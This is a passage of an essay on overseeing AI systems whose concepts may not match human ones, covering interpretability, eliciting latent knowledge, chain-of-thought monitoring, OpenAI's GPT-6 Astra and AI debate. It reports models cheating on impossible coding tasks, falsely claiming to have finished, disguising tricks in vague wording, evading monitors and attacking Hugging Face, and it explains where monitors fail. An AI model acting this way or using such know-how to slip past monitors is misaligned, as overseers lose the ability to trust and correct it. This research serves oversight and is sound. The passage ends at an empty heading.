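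Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor*. It is unclear how anyone would measure that, but the estimate is a useful corrective to the "90%" figure, which refers to something else.

The labels deserve some suspicion. People, or AIs trained on human writing, look at the passages that activate a neuron and suggest a phrase for what the passages have in common. This tends to produce a human concept whether or not it is quite the right one. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The title refers to brain researchers who scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people and got what looked like brain activity.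 The better studies now guard against such false findings by comparing their results with those from random networks or random directions.

A label that describes a neuron well on ordinary text may also fail in unfamiliar situations. Those situations matter because, as the blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, researchers took up interpretability largely to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had seen before.

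Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Some such questions can be answered without a complete translation of the model's concepts. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, although they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

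### Could a mind be wholly untranslatable?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a wholly untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense. He took a conceptual scheme to go with a language, so a radically different scheme would go with a language we could not translate at all.

Evidence that we could translate nothing in a system would be equally good evidence that the system was not a language. A system might count as a language because it organises the world or because its sentences fit the facts. Organising requires things to organise, such as objects and events, and a language that picks these out gives a translator somewhere to start. Davidson argued that fitting the facts just means being true, so an untranslatable language would have mostly true sentences that can't be translated. But our best account of truth, from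 the logician Alfred Tarski, relies on translation. On that account, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Without any translation, we can't make sense of the idea that the sentences are true.

Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that people whose minds never developed beyond the age of nine could use Davidson's argument to conclude that general relativity contained nothing for them to miss. A defender of Davidson can reply that such people would share most ordinary talk with other adults, so translation would fail only partially. That seems right, but the part that can't be translated is what matters to an overseer, who could miss a great deal in it.

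Davidson was more cautious about partial failure of translation. He argued that an interpreter has to work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time, and can only do so by assuming that they are mostly right. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat, it is often sensible to conclude that the friend uses the word differently.

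An AI that inspects bridges might agree with engineers about which are "safe" in 997 cases out of 1,000, and in the other three call a bridge safe when they don't. It may have detected something about the steel that the engineers missed, or it may have learned a slightly different concept, such as "no inspector will report a fault". Interpreting the AI charitably is risky for an overseer, even though charity is a good policy for understanding a friend and the 997 agreements seem to justify it here. Charity settles doubtful cases in the AI's favour, and one of the three bridges may be about to collapse.

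### A reporter that tells people what they would believe

Suppose the bridge inspector's network does carry the information that a bridge is unsound. Extracting that information is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described in 2021. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its predictions but that may not appear in its answers.

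In one example, an AI runs the defences of a vault that holds a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The vault's owners add a *reporter*, a second program that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions in English, such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases that people have judged by looking at the camera footage.

This training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* finds what the AI's internal state implies about the diamond and puts it into English. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the screen and gives that answer. Suppose that in two of 1,000 training cases, a thief has taken the diamond and put a photograph in front of the camera.

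| Situation | Training cases | Person's judgement | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, camera working | 700 | there | there | there |
| Diamond gone, camera working | 298 | gone | gone | gone |
| Diamond gone, photograph in front of camera | 2 | there | gone | there |

The translator is always right, but it matches only 998 of the 1,000 human judgements. The simulator matches all of them, so training favours it. If the thieves later use photographs in 100 of every 1,000 cases, the simulator will be wrong in exactly those 100, and its owners will not notice.

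Better labels don't fully solve this. If the owners catch and remove the two bad cases, both reporters match every remaining judgement, and training will produce whichever is easier to learn. Which one that is depends partly on the question Yudkowsky and Wentworth dispute. If the AI represents diamonds much as people do, translation is simple, and training may well produce the translator. If it represents the vault in terms nobody would recognise, translation is long and complicated, and simulating a person could be easier, especially for a system trained on a lot of human writing. Christiano, Cotra and Xu examined many training schemes meant to favour the translator and described a way each could fail.

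Experiments on existing models are more encouraging than that worst case. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes of the models' middle layers could usually still recover the right answer. The best method closed 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. But the researchers could tell which probes worked because they had planted the errors and knew every answer. The overseers who most need this method would not have those answers to check the probes against.

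Models can also hold knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers, even when nobody intended this. In *Part 2* of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested methods that developers use to make a model forget hazardous material. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### New words for machine concepts

All these approaches try to put machine concepts into existing words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people should coin new words for these concepts. Kim also worked on the study that taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

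Adding a word to a language model is simple. Each word the model can read has its own list of numbers, called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add an embedding for an invented word and train only those numbers, using examples of the concept it stands for. A user can then put the word in an ordinary sentence. One of their words controls how long answers are, and another makes answers more varied.

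Those are human concepts that people already had words for. A follow-up later in 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, also asked models what their new words meant. To check a model's definition, the researchers replaced the word with the definition in a prompt and measured whether the behaviour stayed the same. This is a good test because a definition that merely sounds right will fail it.

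Some of the definitions contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, which look unrelated to people but have much the same effect on a model. For example, "lack" was such a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers, though nobody would guess that a "lack" answer means a short one. The experiment showed that the model uses an English word slightly differently than we do, which is a small, harmless case of translation partly failing.

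People can use a new word for a concept before they understand it, as they did with "gene", which was coined in 1909, decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. They can look for cases where the word does and doesn't apply, and gradually learn what it covers. But someone has to notice the concept before anyone can collect examples of it to train on.

### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

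Another approach is to train the model to produce work that others can check, without translating its concepts. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using primary-school maths problems. They first trained a strong model only to get the right answers. It got better at the problems, but its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging the solutions.

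The researchers then trained models in a game. A "helpful" model wrote correct solutions and was rewarded if a much smaller model, the verifier, accepted them. A "sneaky" model wrote wrong solutions meant to fool the verifier, which was trained to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool. People who had not taken part in the training also became better at judging the helpful model's solutions, so training the model to write clearly for a small verifier also made its work clearer to humans.

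The model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained purely for correct answers, a gap the researchers called a legibility tax. The models were weak by 2026 standards and worked on problems that current systems solve easily, so the figure of one half is mainly of historical interest. Training for checkability could still plausibly limit accuracy wherever the best route to an answer is hard to explain.

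One possible way to avoid the tax is to let one model solve the problem by any method and have a second model rewrite the solution for a weaker reader. But the rewriter is in the same position as the reporter in the vault. If it is rewarded for convincing the reader, it may write a convincing explanation that isn't the real reason for the answer. The people who rewrote the Riemann proof didn't face this risk with the argument itself, because Lean checked every version, but most explanations have no such check.

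Legibility training also needs problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody could tell the helpful solutions from the sneaky ones. Overseers would therefore have to hope that the strong model still writes clearly on problems that only it can solve.

### Does safety require human-like concepts?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether a safe AI needs to think like a person. He was replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that current methods will produce AIs with a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a powerful AI acting on them would be catastrophic.

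Carlsmith thinks the conclusion depends on what people ask of the AI. If its job were to reshape the world according to its own long-term goals, small errors in those goals could be disastrous. But developers can aim for an AI that follows instructions and rejects certain actions, such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown. Its reasons for rejecting them needn't be human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

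Carlsmith also doubts that current AIs are as strange as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. These AIs learn early in training what words like "honesty" mean, which makes such concepts more likely to shape their motives, though an AI could understand honesty and not care about it. When AIs have misbehaved, they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task. He admits that this evidence is skewed, because researchers are more likely to find concepts they can recognise.

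The argument shows that an AI's concepts don't all have to match human ones, just as a guard dog doesn't need to understand property law. But much of the difficulty remains in the phrase "situations it actually meets", since these can include new situations, and Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make an AI's behavior in those harder to predict. KataGo was reliable in the situations it normally met, but not in others that somebody deliberately searched for. Carlsmith considers it "extremely dangerous" to depend on the strange drives of an AI smarter than people to keep it from seeking power over them, and wants any period in which people must do so to be short.

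## Does monitoring a model's written reasoning still work when the reasoning becomes less human?

Reasoning models already put much of their thinking into words, so an overseer may not have to translate their internal concepts. A *monitor*, usually another AI, can read a model's chain of thought and flag signs that the model is cheating, lying or exceeding its instructions. Investigators relied on chains of thought after several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, who said that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

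### Why the text is informative

A language model writes one token at a time. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, the computation for each token moves up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers have computed for this token and earlier ones. Information from a high layer can get back to a low one only through the token the model writes, which enters at the bottom of the stack in the next round. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through the text at some point.

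Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation. The model can do an 80-step calculation without passing any intermediate results through its written text. If a calculation has 1,000 steps and each step needs the result of the one before, the model must pass intermediate results through the text at least nine times.

Models also write down a lot of reasoning they could have done silently. This helps monitors too, but it is less dependable, because a model could stop doing it without becoming less capable.

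The way developers train these models is another reason to expect candid reasoning. Pachocki explains that OpenAI rewards a model for the outcome of its reasoning and tries not to grade the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable. Models that misbehave often write about it plainly in their reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues give examples such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

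The argument about layers has limits. It shows that information must pass through the text, but people may not understand it, since a model could in principle give words private meanings. A model can also do part of its thinking inside its layers, so a harmless-looking chain of thought may omit the part that matters. It is also an open question whether the most serious harms require long reasoning.

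An overseer can be unable to follow a model's reasoning because the model's language becomes strange, because it uses plain language for unfamiliar ideas, or because it doesn't write its reasoning down.

### Strange language

OpenAI's model o3, released in 2025, sometimes wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its chain of thought. The example comes from an online discussion of the essay *The unintelligibility is ours*. Participants also cite word counts from some tests in which "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, wrote 0.55% of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. These foreign words often fitted the meaning of the surrounding English.

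Other companies' models do this too. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning and then gave clear answers. Claude models' reasoning was easier to read.

People disagree about whether the odd words help the model reason. One participant in the discussion doubts that o3 learned them as an efficient code, because such a code would be unlikely to repeat the same word several times in a row. On this view, o3's language drifted because nothing in its training rewarded it for writing like a person. A commenter on *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* suggests that an odd word might push a model into a useful way of processing, much as the commenter silently chants "math math math" to get into the right frame of mind for mathematics.

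Part of the disagreement may come from treating o3's endless repetitions and its use of words with shifted meanings as one habit. A participant who helped study o3 reports that the repetitions came almost entirely from safety training, late in the process. Before that, o3 had few such repetitions but already used words with shifted meanings. The repetitions could be useless even if the shifted meanings help o3 reason.

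Researchers can test whether a piece of written reasoning matters by changing it and seeing whether the model's answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes experiments that corrupt one step of a chain of thought, delete everything after it, and make the model continue from there. The model relied on the written reasoning when a task was hard for it, but the reasoning had little effect on the answer when the task was easy. The same kind of edit could show whether o3's odd words affect its answers, and the result may well differ between easy and hard problems.

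If a model has learned to produce presentable reasoning, a monitor can't tell from its clarity whether anything is missing. A participant in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* argues that unusually neat reasoning should make people suspect that a company has trained the model to reason neatly. Another says Anthropic has reported that it rewarded Claude's reasoning directly but stopped with Claude 4.5, though the newer models still learned from their predecessors' reasoning.

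### Plain language, unfamiliar ideas

A chain of thought in perfect English could still depend on a concept its reader doesn't know, as Claude's chain of theta lifts would for most people. There is little direct evidence that monitors face this problem. The closest is from *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI judges could assess technical reasoning about computer security.

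Li and colleagues had a DeepSeek model look for vulnerabilities in code. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, the DeepSeek model's reasoning and final answer, and a reference answer. On 59 new cases, the jury matched the human grade 42% of the time. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

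In one case, the DeepSeek model argued that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this argument, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure the text stop at the same null character as the functions that copy it.

The jury failed because it didn't check a plausible explanation, not because the concepts were alien. Any experienced C programmer knows what a null character does. Li and colleagues expect newer models to be better judges, but a monitor that can miss errors in reasoning built from concepts it knows will probably do worse when the concepts are new.

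### Thinking that models do not write down

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured how much mathematics models can do without written reasoning. It gave them competition problems, required an immediate answer, and estimated how long a problem would take a human at the point where a model's success rate fell to half. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for its successor, GPT-6 Astra (released 3 September 2026), according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

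The Institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the higher figure. It also had little time to run the tests. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would have expected between five and nine minutes, based on Astra's general ability. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, because OpenAI does not offer customers a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off. Mowshowitz also points out that the Institute's chart leaves out Claude and Gemini, so it doesn't show whether Astra is unusual among leading models.

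### Scoring legibility and coverage

To notice when a model's reasoning becomes less useful to monitors, developers need to measure how useful it is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores two properties from 0 to 4. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the text. *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning that someone with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer. A chain of thought could have full coverage but no legibility if it is in a language the user can't read, or full legibility but no coverage if it only says that the model will now solve the problem.

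An AI scores each chain of thought for legibility and coverage. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this scorer by deliberately damaging good chains of thought. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut the legibility score to half the maximum or less. Removing important steps lowered the coverage score but often not the legibility score. They then scored five models on hard questions in science, mathematics and logic. They used only chains of thought that led to correct answers, so that a model's confusion about a problem would not lower its score.

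| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

DeepSeek-R1's near-perfect legibility score is hard to reconcile with the finding that it often writes nonsense. The restriction to correct answers may explain some of the difference, and the choice of questions and graders probably matters too. The scores are also less reliable for unfamiliar ideas, because the AI grader has to estimate what a person could follow and may give full marks to a step that only another AI could understand.

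### Testing what a monitor can detect

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measure monitors directly. They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, so it depends on the monitor as well as on the model. If a model reasons openly in French and the monitor can't read French, the model is unmonitorable for that monitor. These OpenAI researchers use three kinds of test:

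- In an *intervention* test, they change something about the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- In a *process* test, they choose problems with only a few known methods of solution and ask whether the monitor can find one of those methods in the reasoning behind a correct answer.
- In an *outcome-property* test, they establish some fact about the outcome independently and ask whether the monitor can predict it. For example, if a model passes all the checks on an impossible coding task, it must have cheated.

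The score multiplies two rates:

monitorability = (share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of other cases that it leaves alone)

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores about 0.86, and one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. If a model cheats once in 100 tasks, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate but scores 0 on this measure.

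Intervention tests must also estimate how many answers the hint caused, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points. Nobody can tell which individual answers it caused, but a good monitor should flag at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the D answers.

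Unfamiliar ideas cause the most trouble for the process tests. One problem asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and experts listed three acceptable ways to solve it using the theory of relativity. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this approach assumes the model does not reason with "alien or novel" concepts. If a model found a fourth way, its score would fall, but nobody could tell from the score whether the model had invented a method or left out a known one.

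OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported encouraging results. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only a model's actions and final answers. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, though it used more compute. A weak monitor also caught more when it had more time to think, especially if it could read the chain of thought. Two large training runs showed no lasting decline in monitorability.

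Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest of the models tested, but the comparison with other companies' models was limited. Guan and colleagues couldn't include the Claude 4 models or recent versions of Gemini, whose developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

### Faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It can be monitorable without being faithful. For example, if a model cheats for one reason and writes down another, a monitor may still notice the cheating.

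Li and colleagues argue that each property needs its own evidence. In one experiment, a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong answer led a model to change its answer. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 selected cases by whether the model had switched. Seven attempts to find a place in the network responsible for the switch failed, so the monitor's success did not show that anyone understood the mechanism. It also didn't show much about the value of written reasoning, because a simple rule that used only the final answers got all 22 right too.

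Most oversight depends on monitorability. To stop a fraudulent payment, a person needs to know that it is fraudulent, but does not need a full account of how the model decided to make it. Faithfulness matters more when people rely on the stated reasons themselves, as a doctor might when a model suggests a diagnosis.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Nine months after the encouraging results, OpenAI reported a substantial fall in monitorability. It ran an expanded version of the same tests on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol under ordinary conditions, without encouraging either model to avoid detection. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, as did monitors that read everything, including actions and answers. Monitors that read only actions and answers did better on Astra, partly because its final answers more often mentioned what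 had influenced them.

Most of the fall came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, often left out the evidence a monitor needed, and were more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three sets of tests, which involved harmful side tasks, impossible coding problems and missing medical evidence.

The gap remained in two other sets. One added a patient's own guess about the diagnosis to a medical question. The guess shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that appeared unrelated to it. Astra's wording was also vaguer in places. When it cheated on an impossible coding task, it often described the trick as a normal way to organise code, whereas Sol more openly called it a way round the rule. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

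The three reasons Pachocki gives for relying less on monitoring fit these results fairly well. First, models now mix reasoning with messages and tool calls, and developers have to supervise some of that material, so supervised and unsupervised text are harder to separate. Second, models control their own reasoning better. When OpenAI asked for chains of thought in a particular style, such as all lowercase, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Third, the UK Institute's estimate, even if inflated, suggests that Astra can do much more without writing anything. When testers told Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded, mainly on tasks that needed little written reasoning.

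### Recurrent depth

Two days before Astra's release, many people already had another explanation for why it might be hard to monitor. The technology publication *The Information* had reported that Astra used *recurrent depth*, also known as a looped transformer. Such a model runs each token through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Raschka, an AI researcher, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice, so it has the depth of a 44-layer model but stores only 22 layers.

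Looping matters to monitors because it lets a model take more steps between tokens. If the imaginary model with 100 layers ran through them ten times per token, it could finish its 1,000-step calculation without writing a word. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to estimate how many consecutive steps a model can take without writing them down. The non-profit's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* calls on companies to publish externally verified information about this.

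OpenAI says that Astra's architecture is not the main cause of the decline. Pachocki said publicly that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes this as fairly reassuring, because 32 layers used twice should be no harder to monitor than 64 layers used once.

A factor of two may still matter. The same post cites experiments on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of problem a model could solve without written reasoning. If that held for Astra, doubling its depth would multiply that length by about six, which is most of the jump the UK Institute measured. This estimate is rough, because the experiments had several confounding factors and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. Still, Pachocki's statement does not rule out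 architecture as an explanation, especially as it compares Astra with GPT-4 and not with Sol.

Mowshowitz accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline but thinks the decline is too large for ability alone to explain. He suspects that looping also contributed, as did changes in training data, which now contain many descriptions of companies monitoring chains of thought. Other critics worry more about later models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asks whether OpenAI could simply increase the number of loops. Kahn reports fears that competitors will copy the technique and take it further, until nobody can read any of a model's reasoning.

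### How much of the decline comes from unfamiliar ideas?

On the published evidence, most of Astra's decline comes from reasoning that is shorter or missing, and a little probably comes from strange language. The UK Institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier models and uses more phrases with no clear meaning, though people can generally understand it and some of the phrases would make sense with more context. OpenAI does not attribute any of the decline to ideas that the monitor could not follow.

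That absence is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the tests check for familiar things, such as whether a hint changed an answer or a model cheated, so they would seldom reveal an unfamiliar idea. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may follow ideas that a person would not. Unwritten reasoning can also involve any concepts. If Astra solved a half-hour problem without writing down its reasoning, its chain of thought would be empty whether it used school algebra or a method nobody had ever seen.

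Having models write more may help overseers recover some of the oversight they have lost. Astra's longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and an earlier study by Guan and colleagues found that monitors did substantially better in many tests after someone asked the model follow-up questions. Asking a model to be open doesn't seem to be enough. When OpenAI told Astra to be more monitorable on impossible coding tasks, monitors caught no more of its cheating than before.

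### Looking for bad aims

A monitor that looks for bad aims may succeed without following a model's argument. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra was given a programming job and a separate mathematics problem hard enough to need written reasoning. A monitor that could see everything Astra wrote and did, and was told to look for irrelevant mathematics, detected it every time. The monitor only had to recognize that the mathematics was unrelated to the programming job, not check whether it was correct.

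Unfamiliar ideas may interfere less with monitoring a model's aims than with checking its arguments. A model could use number theory that nobody has seen before and still write in plain English that it intends to mislead its users.

But it may not need to write that down. The argument about layers applies to long calculations, and a decision to lie can be very short. Guan and colleagues saw this in tasks made impossible by a broken tool or missing information. Some models claimed to have finished, and their chains of thought showed no sign of the lie. If models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down, short thoughts about which goal to pursue could disappear from the text while pages of technical work remain.

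More elaborate schemes should stay visible in the written reasoning for longer. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, probably require planning that a model can't yet do silently. Monitoring actions also helps, since OpenAI's tests suggest many highly destructive acts would look suspicious even without the reasoning. Deliberately poor work is harder to catch from actions alone because it looks like an honest mistake.

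### Reading activations as well as text

A network's activations exist whether or not the model writes anything, so monitors could read them too. Pachocki sees great value in combining activations with written reasoning, and OpenAI was investigating such methods when it released Astra.

The evidence so far is mixed. In a security experiment, Li and colleagues trained probes to detect from a model's activations whether its reasoning contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but programs that read only the text did about as well. The activations did carry information that the model used. When the researchers suppressed the pattern linked to identifying a vulnerability, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases when they suppressed random patterns.

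A probe that is only as informative as the written reasoning adds little when that reasoning is available. It could add much more when the chain of thought is empty, but this experiment doesn't test that, because the researchers recorded the model's activations while it was rereading its own written reasoning.

As with AlphaZero, probes find only what people know to look for, though this matters less when people are looking for a model's aims than for mathematical ideas. Finding the right examples to train probes on is harder. Researchers could train a probe on cases where a model writes down that it is cheating, then use it on cases where the model writes nothing. This would work only if cheating looks the same inside the network in both cases, which researchers couldn't check from the empty chains of thought.

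## Can a debate between AIs be judged by someone who does not share their concepts?

A monitor that reads a model's text or activations has to notice problems by itself. In a *debate*, a second, equally capable AI tries to expose those problems, and a weaker judge decides who is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train systems that know more than their trainers.

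The two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements before the judge picks a winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether this is true.

### How a debate shrinks a question

Suppose an AI called Alice changes a large program, and the change is too long for a human reviewer to read. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about it might go. A second AI, Bob, claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. Bob disputes one step, saying that the software library it uses doesn't behave as Alice claims. Alice cites the library's documentation,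 and Bob replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed.

Nobody checks most of Alice's claims. But if Alice lies about any of them, Bob can steer the debate towards that one.

Counting primes shows how much work debate can save the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 37,607,912,019 primes below a trillion, which is one too many. She must say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half, and the two counts must add up to her total. At least one count is wrong, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice must split that half in the same way. After about 40 splits, only one number is left. The judge has only had to check about 40 additions and test whether that number is prime. If Alice had given correct counts from the start, Bob would have had no wrong count to pick.

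### Why a limited judge could be enough

Irving and colleagues generalise this example with a theorem about *polynomial-time* judges, whose working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. They prove that for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which a debate between perfect players gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. It includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns.

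A judge working alone can solve only problems that are easy to solve. If Alice may offer a solution, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. Once Bob may reply, the question becomes whether Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply. With more turns, it becomes:

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1

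In words, Alice can make a statement *x*₁ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₂), she has an answer (*x*₃), and so on, until the judge *H* reads the question *q* and the whole exchange and decides for Alice. Complexity theorists had already proved that every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form, with a polynomial number of turns.

The judge doesn't need to understand either side's strategy. A beginner who can count territory can tell who won a game between two Go masters without knowing why they made any of their moves. If both played perfectly, the result also shows which side had the better starting position.

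The amount of the debate a judge must read may not be a serious limit either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the bits of a debate that a judge has to inspect and finds that very few can be enough, even for complex problems.

But real debaters don't play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies. The theorem also lets a mathematician choose a judge to fit the problem. For counting primes, the judge is a program that can add and test for primality. A human judge may lack the concepts needed to judge the last claim in the debate.

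### When the last claim contains unknown words

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference:

- The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
- Forgetful functors are unique.
- Left adjoints are unique.
- So the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

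If both debaters accept the first three lines, a judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that the fourth follows. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, and the word "unique" shows why it should. When mathematicians say a functor's left adjoint is unique, they mean that any two are equivalent in a precise sense, not that there is only one. Alice could use the word loosely in one line and strictly in the next. The judge would not notice the change unless Bob pointed it out, and would then have to understand the difference.

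Other unfamiliar terms cause no trouble. Suppose Alice says that dominoes can't cover the mutilated chessboard because the board has a "charge" of 2 and every domino has a charge of 0. Asked what this means, Alice explains that a square is odd if its row and column numbers add up to an odd number, and even otherwise. The charge of a group of squares is the number of odd squares minus the number of even ones. Bob disputes that every domino has a charge of 0, so Alice asks for a counterexample. Bob offers the domino that covers columns 5 and 6 of row 3. The judge adds 3 and 5 to get 8, and 3 and 6 to get 9, so the domino covers one even square and one odd one, and its charge is 0. The judge only had to add, because "charge" is an abbreviation for something the judge already understands. (It is the old colouring under another name.)

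Suppose an AI bridge inspector calls a bridge unsafe because one joint is "slack", a pattern the AI learned from vibration records. The AI explains that a slack joint responds "late" to a passing lorry. But the delay that counts as late depends on how "loaded" the neighbouring joints are, and a loaded joint is one that takes up vibration from slack joints, so the explanation is circular. The AI could instead print out its entire calculation, and the judge could check any multiplication in it. That would show that the network classified the joint as slack, but not that slack joints fail.

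The judge cannot decide this debate because explaining "slack" never leads to a claim that the judge can settle and that also bears on safety. The length of the explanation is not the problem, since a debate follows only one path through it. If each term needed ten others to explain it, for nine levels, the last level would contain a billion terms, but the debate would take only nine steps.

The debaters could argue about how well "slack" predicts failure instead of what it means. A judge can look up how many of the last 200 joints the AI called slack later failed. This checks the AI's results instead of its argument but, like KataGo's record, provides little evidence about unusual cases, such as unusual bridges. If there are no records, the judge can at best admit to not knowing. Irving and colleagues consider honest ignorance acceptable but warn that successful lies could be disastrous.

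### Flaws that nobody can find

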